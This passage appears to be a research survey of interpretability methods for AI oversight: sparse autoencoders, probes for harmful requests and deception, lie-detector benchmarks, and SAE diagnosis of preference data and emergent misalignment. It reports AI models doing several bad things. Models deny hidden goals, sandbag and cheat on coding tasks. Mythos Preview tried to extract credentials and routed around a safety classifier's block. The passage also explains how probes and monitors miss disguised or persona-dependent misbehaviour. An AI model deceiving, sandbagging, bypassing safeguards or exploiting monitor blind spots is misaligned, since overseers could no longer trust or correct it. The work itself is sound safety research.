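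The SAEs performed poorly partly because of their labels, which came from an automated pipeline that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Choosing a feature using the training examples instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but it did not improve steering.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical safety problem, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. After this and parallel work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

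### Better labels and random dictionaries

Two studies from 2026 complicate these results, one in favour of SAEs and one against. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the SAE results on AxBench reflected bad labels more than bad features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They kept the 50 best matches, tuned the steering strength for each, and scored the results the way AxBench did.

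On several forums, steering with these features scored close to the published result for LoRA and far above what Wu and colleagues had found for SAEs. Features that the researchers chose only for matching a tag steered nearly as well as features that had also passed a check of their effect on the model's writing. So SAE features with good labels can have the effects those labels suggest.

But the comparison with LoRA favours the SAE method. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, while the new concepts were simpler and were included only if the SAE had a good match for them. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, and it still beat the SAEs. The new method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main reasons for using an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research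 than in products.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality distinguish a good dictionary from a random one. They first made synthetic activations, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Missing rare directions matters for safety work because the concepts of interest may be rare.

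They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at random values. In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions stay random, and the only thing training adjusts is when each one is active. In the *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine when each feature is active stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and directions. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at least 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

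The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the full SAE. Language models given descriptions of its features predicted when those features would be active almost as well, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. The soft-frozen version matched or beat the full SAE on a test of editing facts inside the model, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

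However, the soft-frozen directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that training has found. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a soft-frozen direction with a learned one far more closely than chance would. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse. They explained only 58–60% of the variance, and they scored 0.57–0.63 on fact editing, against 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. Yet a frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at classifying texts with a single feature, at 0.70, probably because one of its 73,728 features will fit any given concept by chance.

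Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. A convincing label and a good reconstruction score are not enough reason for a developer to trust a feature. Newer designs haven't clearly solved the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released over about 14 months and found that newer ones did slightly better at classification, but the trend was not statistically significant.

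### Probes on live traffic

Plain probes have done much better. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users. A language model can do the same job by reading each prompt, but it has to process the whole text again, while the probe uses activations Gemini has already computed to produce its answer.

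Long prompts were the main difficulty. For example, a user might hide a 10-token request for an attack in 100,000 tokens of harmless code. If a linear probe scores each attack token 20 and every other token −1, the average is about −0.998, and the probe misses the request. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but the longer a prompt is, the more likely it is that some harmless token will also score high. One probe that used the maximum flagged 44% of long, harmless prompts. The probe the team selected for further tests instead averages the scores within a sliding window of 10 tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and then takes the highest window average.

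This change in design avoided the cost of training a probe directly on long prompts, which also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The table compares the selected probe with a simple averaging probe and with two Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
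| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 55.41% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 27.41% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 41.76% | 20.65% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 3.71% | 2.04% |

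The selected probe beat the smaller judge overall and came close to the larger one, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but in their detailed results it scores 2.50% (lower is better), behind both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The margins of error are wide enough that the order is uncertain. However, the probe's weakness against disguised attacks is large, and it matters in practice because real attackers adapt.

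The best arrangement was a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. A cascade with Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about one fiftieth as much. This is a stronger argument for internal signals than the probe's low cost alone, because each method can correct some of the other's mistakes.

### A worked cost comparison

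The following example shows where such a large difference in cost comes from. The volumes and prices are assumptions:

- A developer serves a million requests a day, each 2,000 tokens long, with a model whose activation vectors have 10,000 entries.
- The judge is a smaller language model with 10 billion weights. It reads each request plus 500 tokens of instructions, at a price of $0.10 per million tokens.
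- The probe passes each token's activation through a layer of 100 units, the width that Kramár and colleagues used.

The judge needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations per token (two per weight). Processing 2.5 billion tokens a day takes 5 × 10¹⁹ operations and costs $250. The probe needs about 2 × 10,000 × 100 = 2 million operations per token, or 4 × 10¹⁵ a day. The judge's daily arithmetic is therefore 12,500 times the probe's, and at the same price per operation the probe would cost two cents a day. A cascade that sent 2% of requests to the judge would cost about $5 a day.

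But the probe also has a fixed cost, because someone has to collect labelled examples, train the probe, and retrain it when the model changes. If this takes $20,000 of staff time, the savings cover it after 80 days. A team that only wants to check 10,000 transcripts before a release can have the judge read them all for $2.50, so building a probe just for that would not be worth the money.

The probe's advantage also depends on the main model having already computed the activations. If the developer wants to score 2 billion tokens of stored text, such as training documents, the main model has to process them first. A model with 100 billion weights needs 4 × 10²⁰ operations to do this, eight times as many as the judge needs. Probes therefore take little extra compute when monitoring a model while it works, including during reinforcement learning, but not necessarily when filtering data.

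If people have to review each flagged request, their time will soon cost more than running either classifier. Suppose 100 of the million daily requests are real attacks. At the table's error rates for short prompts, the selected probe and Flash would each catch about 91 of them. The probe would also flag roughly 7,000 harmless requests and Flash about 3,000, so only 1.3% of the probe's flags and 2.9% of Flash's would be real attacks.

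### When a classifier has to explain itself

Accuracy and cost are not the only things that matter. If software accuses a student of submitting AI-written work, the student and the teacher need to know why. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built detectors whose decisions people can inspect:

1. They ran SAEs on four layers of Gemma 2 2B and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each document.
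2. A language model wrote a short description of each feature. It then had to predict from that description how strongly the feature would respond to other documents.
3. The researchers dropped every feature whose predicted and actual strengths had a correlation below about 0.7.
4. They fitted a linear classifier to the features that were left.

The classifier can then list the features that contributed most to a decision, with their descriptions. The researchers compared this approach with an opaque detector made by fine-tuning the whole model on the same texts. They also applied the SAE method to that detector's activations. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each of the three caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

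| Test texts | Fine-tuned detector | SAE features, original model | SAE features, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training texts | 98.9% | 81.4% | 96.7% |
| New texts, first set | 77.9% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| New texts, second set | 53.2% | 89.2% | 49.1% |
| A separate benchmark (RAID) | 74.9% | 84.4% | 64.5% |

The inspectable classifier built on the original model did much better than the others on new texts. The original model's activations may explain this more than the SAE does, since the SAE classifier built on the fine-tuned model did badly on the same texts. A plain probe on the original activations might do just as well, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The study is good evidence that a classifier can be both inspectable and accurate, but it doesn't show that SAEs made it more accurate.

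Inspecting the features was useful on a second task, detecting AI-written peer reviews. Every classifier the researchers trained on this task was nearly perfect, which made them suspicious. When they looked at the features to find out why, they found one that responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o. A university might reasonably decide that nobody should be accused because of punctuation, and since the features are named, it could remove this one.

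Publishing the descriptions would also help people avoid detection. A language model rewriting AI text to sound human changed the classifier's verdict on at most 8.7% of documents. When it also had the list of active features and three attempts, it changed the verdict on 60–100%. This supports the claim that the classifier relies on the listed features.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), at the bank Barclays, make a similar tradeoff in *Beyond the Black Box*. Their monitor reads an AI agent's activations before each step and predicts whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. A probe on the raw activations predicted better, but they kept the SAE version because an auditor can look up which features caused a warning. They removed a few of these features to test what the monitor relies on, but left for future work whether the same features drive the agent's own decision.

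SAEs also have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because a researcher can check which of an SAE's thousands of features differ between two groups of texts. Dugan and colleagues describe earlier work that used this approach to link expressions of surprise to how many readers engaged with a news story.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find problems in two datasets. One feature led them to wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Another revealed that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could have led them to both problems, though they had found them first with the SAE. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than the probe.

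### Which method suits which task?

| Task | Best starting point | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change what a model writes | Prompting, then fine-tuning | Training has taught the model to follow instructions, and strong steering makes it follow them less well |
| Detect a known problem in heavy traffic | A probe, with a language model for doubtful cases | The activations already exist, and the two methods make different mistakes |
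| Check a small set of transcripts | A language model as judge | It needs no labelled examples or special training |
| Explain a classifier's decisions | SAE features with tested descriptions | A reviewer can inspect and remove single features, sometimes at a cost in accuracy |
| Look for a problem nobody has described | SAEs or verbalizers, alongside black-box tests | They can suggest a hypothesis without labelled examples |

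A developer can also use these methods in sequence. An SAE or a verbalizer can point to a possible problem, and a few hundred labelled examples may then be enough to train a probe that needs little compute for routine checks.

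## When can a reading of a model's internals be trusted?

A developer who trains a probe on a few hundred examples still has to know whether it measures what its name suggests. The same goes for SAE features. When someone says that a model "represents deception" at some point in a transcript, the statement can contain three separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
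|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | A probe classifies new texts correctly, including texts unlike its training data | The model may ignore the information |
| The model uses it | Changing the activations along this direction changes the behaviour, and equally large changes in irrelevant directions don't | The direction may stand for something else |
| The label is right | The label predicts the readings in cases where other plausible labels predict different ones | Nobody may have thought of the best label |

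Evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to another, as the linear probes in AxBench showed by detecting concepts well and steering badly.

Labels are the hardest of the three to settle. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where it has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron makes it choose the masculine form. The neuron might stand for "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or for "male", in which case it is only applying Spanish grammar. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so similar sentences fit both labels. Researchers can tell which label is right by testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses, where the two labels predict opposite results.

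### Deception probes and Liars' Bench

Deception probes are a good test case because researchers have tried the same method on many kinds of lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the method in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Researchers have a model state the same simple facts twice, once pretending to be an honest person and once a deceptive one. They then train a linear probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe has to detect the intention to deceive instead of whether the statement is true.

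In the original results, the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on tests such as one where the model conceals insider trading. On a role-playing test, it caught 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens although the probe judges a response by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

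The recipe did much worse on other kinds of lies. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On one dataset, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, the AUC was 0.374, which means the lies tended to score as more honest than the honest answers.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of this type perform close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does know. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this dataset. The same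 kind of probe on the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the standard threshold.

Wrong labels may explain some of the failures. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check another of the benchmark's datasets, and the model rejected the answer labelled correct in 34% of the samples marked as lies. They therefore built their own test, using 13 models they had trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. They kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that belief.

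The original type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks lies above honest answers, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still partly rank the answers, but the threshold set using ordinary conversations was wrong for these models. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, although the researchers' method of selecting lies favoured it.

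### What the probes detect instead of lies

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated what eight published probes had learned. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged, and had it answer once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

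Most of the probes did well on this, but they could have been detecting the role from the system prompt. So the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same role-playing prompt. They also built a test in which only the false answer follows the instructions. For example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the response is either [11] or (13). The table gives AUCs for four of the published probes and a new one.

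| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same role-playing prompt | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe: statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

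All four published probes did far worse than guessing on the instruction test, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect disobedience. In part of the new probe's training data, the false answer is the obedient one, so the probe can't rely on obedience to identify true answers. Its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising because the researchers designed the data for that purpose. The improvement under the same role-playing prompt is better evidence. But other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for such confusions, yet its AUC under the role-playing prompt was 0.171.

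Wording can similarly mislead a detector. In the Liars' Bench dataset about denied knowledge, 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials, so checking for a denial gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Directions they had built from deceptive role-play then did no better on Llama than random directions. A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer did better, separating lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

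A high overall score can also hide a failure on the lies that matter most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a lie detector on Llama 3.3 70B. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test were spontaneous, meaning the model had not been instructed to deceive. The detector separated instructed lies from the truth almost perfectly but could barely tell spontaneous lies from the truth.

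### One broad probe or several narrow ones?

Natarajan and colleagues think that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Their best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is a ceiling, because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could come close to it, but an auditor of a new model may not know which type to expect.

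Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead trained broad probes on far more varied data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a false statement, usually one that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Some of their probes read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested whether the probes could tell if a model's denial of having a particular goal was true, using eight models with a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie for only one of them. A probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995, which would have been impossible from the text alone.

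This is strong evidence that better training data fixes much of the problem. The probe's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The lowest AUC was 0.63, for a model that deliberately does badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal of doing badly, and the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but confirming it requires another way to establish what the model believes, and Cooney and colleagues point out that any such method is itself a kind of lie detector.

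A probe's reading can also depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. When the system prompt said the customer was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. An auditor who never triggers the harmful role could therefore get a reassuring reading from a dangerous model.

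### Scores for SAE labels

Language models usually write the labels for SAE features. Another model then scores each label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the labels, and the phrasing. On both models they studied, and for all four scoring methods, these choices together caused more variation than the design of the SAE. With one method on a small model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

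Average scores change little between samples, which hides how much the top-scoring features change. For three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. A team that picks its ten "most interpretable" features for monitoring may be picking them largely by luck.

The test data can also give away the answers. Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, stores scoring runs for features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The scorer is given 17-token snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In 91.3% of the snippets where the feature is active, its strongest activation falls on the middle token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests a rule that ignores the label and counts the marked tokens as fitting it whenever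 the middle token is marked. Across 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code because the website doesn't store them.

There is no sign that the language models used this shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gives the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 means little if a rule that never reads the label can score higher. Shuffling the labels among the features is a better check. Chen did this on ordinary text cut at random points. One scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

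### Distorted and incomplete dictionaries

A good label is of little use if the feature arose by chance in training. In many models a few activations are enormous, so up to 99.9% of the variance can lie along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that SAEs with different random starting points reconstruct this direction from different combinations of features.

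These features dominate the rankings that researchers use to find important ones. A common method removes each feature in turn and ranks it by how much worse the model's predictions become. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. Removing one of these features worsens predictions mainly because the others no longer cancel out its side effects. So even a causal test can mislead, because the effect comes from how the SAE divided up the activation and doesn't show that the model uses that feature's direction.

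The dominant direction also inflates variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy. If this direction holds 99.9% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an error of 0.03% of the total variance is 30% of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained.

A proposed correction removes the direction before training the SAE and adds it back afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Even with the correction, only 44–68% of features in the whole dictionary recur.

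A dictionary can also lack a concept, because its contents depend on the text used to train it. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data but that failed on ordinary web text. Anthropic suspected such a gap when its verbalizer's descriptions of Mythos Preview mentioned graders but its SAE showed nothing. If no deception feature is active, the model may not be representing deception, or the dictionary may have no feature for it. A developer can narrow this down by checking whether a deception feature responds to clear examples of deception in the same kind of text. Verbalizers have no fixed dictionary, but they invent details.

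### A label may not predict an effect

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a feature, which may not match how the feature affects behaviour. When Mythos Preview tried to extract credentials from another program's memory, a feature for unsafe or risky code was active. Anthropic found that features for transgressive actions, such as breaking rules or taking unsafe steps, made the action more likely in some contexts, as their labels suggest. In others, they made the transgression more prominent to the model, which led to caution or refusal. A developer who suppressed such a feature to make the model safer might therefore make it less cautious.

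A feature's label can also suggest the wrong motive. In another session, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting when starting the program. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check and did not show that it considered this wrong.

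### One bad episode in 10,000

A valid reading can still be impractical if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer runs a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on a million training episodes, and one episode in 10,000 contains serious misconduct. There are 100 bad episodes and 999,900 harmless ones, so the detector raises 9,999 false alarms. Even if it catches every bad episode,

share of flags that are real = 100 / (100 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

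At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them all.

Real detectors also miss many bad episodes at such a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsified claims with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad episodes at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Using this probe at the 1% rate, the developer would find about 19 real cases among some 10,000 flags, or one in 530.

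Those false-alarm rates are also per turn, and an episode can have many turns. If each of 50 turns has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless episodes will contain at least one.

Using a second tool to recheck what the first one flagged, called a cascade, can leave few enough transcripts for people to review. Suppose a language model rereads the 10,000 flagged transcripts, keeps 80% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. Reviewers then get about 15 real cases and 100 false ones, which they can read in under ten hours. However, this depends on the two tools making different mistakes. If both tools misclassify the same odd transcripts, and the language model dismisses only 80% of the false alarms, about 2,000 false alarms remain.

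A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would also leave only about 100 false alarms, but establishing such a low rate takes a lot of data. Even with no false alarms in testing, the developer needs about 30,000 harmless episodes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%.

How many cases a detector must catch depends on its purpose. If 100 episodes share a fault in the training environment, a detector that catches 18.9% of cases will flag about 19 of them, which is plenty for finding the cause. The same rate is far too low for blocking a single catastrophic action, because the detector has to catch that particular one.

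### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability should count as a form of evaluation, alongside benchmarks, but only if its claims meet three standards:

- A claim is *falsifiable* if some test could prove it wrong. Developers need this to repair a known fault, because they have to know whether they have found the cause.
- It is *reproducible* if researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on unfamiliar data. This matters when the output looks fine and the only sign of a problem is internal.
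- It is *predictive* if it specifies what the model will do in conditions that nobody has tried. Developers could then write tests for failures that haven't happened yet.

In one assessment of four families of methods, none meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their predictions on concepts that experts have named. Attention maps show which tokens a model draws information from.

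| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are a position paper's judgements, and the one for the reproducibility of probes looks generous. Training the same deception probe on the same data again will give much the same direction, but what this direction detects changes with the kind of lie. The standards also don't cover whether a method that takes less effort would have led to the same finding.

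Still, they show what evidence would make a suggestive reading usable. If Mythos 5 abandoned its search because of its token budget, changing the budget counter should change how often it stops early, and the effect should recur in other long searches.

A developer should apply the standards more strictly when more depends on the reading. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can provide useful clues in a wider audit, but they think the methods they tested are far from supporting claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Although the broader probes came later and do better on most of the same models, Hollinsworth and colleagues still name false alarms and undetected personas as obstacles to relying on them.

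## Can interpretability predict what training data will teach a model?

Lie detectors look for problems in models that have already been trained. Developers would rather find those problems in the training data, before paying for the training run. The data is text, so people or language models can read it. Interpretability might still help, because a dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of examples and a model can learn things that no single example shows.

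### What preference data rewards

In preference optimization, a label records which of two responses is better but not why. If the chosen responses tend to be more accurate, and also longer and full of bold text, training makes all three traits more likely. Bhalla's group explains this in Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, with a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

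new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how close the model must stay to its starting point. If the reward is a sum of parts, such as one for accuracy and one for bold text, each part multiplies the probability by its own factor. Suppose two equally accurate responses are equally likely before training, β is 0.5, and the labels happen to make bold text worth 0.5 units of reward. After training, the response with bold text is e^(0.5/0.5) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plain one, although nobody meant to reward bold text.

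### Diagnosing a dataset with SAE features

Bhalla and colleagues try to find these unintended rewards before preference training starts. They worked with Dolci, an open dataset, and with a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's examples of good responses. Their "feature-conditioned" procedure starts from concepts in the responses and looks for the places where the labels favour or penalise them:

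1. They run an SAE on both responses in each pair and record how often each feature is active.
2. They group features that tend to be active together, because a single SAE feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour. One group might cover many ways of refusing a request.
3. They cluster the pairs by the feature groups that appear in either response, ignoring which response the label prefers. If the clusters depended on the labels, it would be circular to find that the labels favour a concept within a cluster.
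4. In each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They average the scores over the features in a group.
5. For each cluster and feature group, they take the average score inside the cluster and subtract the average outside it. This removes general tendencies, such as longer chosen responses that activate more features of every kind.
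6. They keep the differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size. A language model then describes the clusters, and a person reads examples.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs involve requests for help with something illegal. In these pairs, a refusal feature is active only in the chosen response 100 times and only in the rejected response 400 times, so its average score is −0.30. In the other 99,000 pairs, the average is +0.02. The difference of −0.32 shows that the labels discourage refusals where a developer would most want them. The average over the whole dataset, about +0.017, would suggest that the labels slightly favour refusing.

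A second, "prompt-conditioned" procedure clusters the prompts by their SAE features, then searches for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses more strongly in one cluster than in the others. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the diagnosis got right

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs. They collected answers to prompts from the dataset before and after this training, and measured how much each feature group had changed. The feature-conditioned predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The prompt-conditioned predictions had an R² of 0.58. Many of the prompt clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

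The 0.9 comes from a favourable test, because the researchers measured the predicted and actual changes with the same SAE, on prompts from the training data, and preference optimization is supposed to make responses more like the chosen ones. Results on separate benchmarks are more convincing. The feature-conditioned procedure had found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and after training on Dolci the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. The same happened in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general decline in refusals.

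The prompt-conditioned procedure found rarer oddities. Some pairs rewarded flattering users about their speculative physics, and others rewarded fan fiction with questionable content. A third group taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, which could make its later test scores misleading. A fourth rewarded adding links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links the trained model produced were invented. All four behaviours increased after training.

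Even a correct diagnosis of one dataset may not predict how the finished model will behave. Bhalla and colleagues filtered examples of the questionable fan fiction out of the preference pairs, but the model still moved towards writing it. They found far more of it in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. Flattery in general was already common before preference training, which changed it only slightly.

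### Emergent misalignment

Counting features in responses works for traits the responses display. Emergent misalignment is harder to predict because the trained model does things that appear nowhere in the data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

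In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

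The researchers then compared the model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning. Of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, ten strongly affected misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character. Steering towards this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

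Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a character who would give them, because this reduces the training loss. The character's other habits would then become stronger too.

The toxic persona feature also gave some early warning of misalignment. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared in behavioural tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became substantially more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed this model had become more deceptive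 and more likely to sabotage oversight.

The cheating model is the better evidence, because it had a real problem that the main test missed. The models trained on mixtures with 5% bad data may have had no problem worth fixing, in which case stopping the run would have been a response to a false alarm. The feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. But the aligned models had trained on narrow sets of good advice or secure code, so it is unclear how often the feature's activation would rise during ordinary, varied post-training.

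This warning also comes only after fine-tuning, and the researchers found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. Finding the feature or the direction may not require such a model, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a persona direction before anyone has trained a misaligned version. Wang and colleagues also note that their case was easy because they already knew about the behaviour, could readily reproduce it, and had caused it with a short, narrow training run.

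### Measuring data against persona vectors

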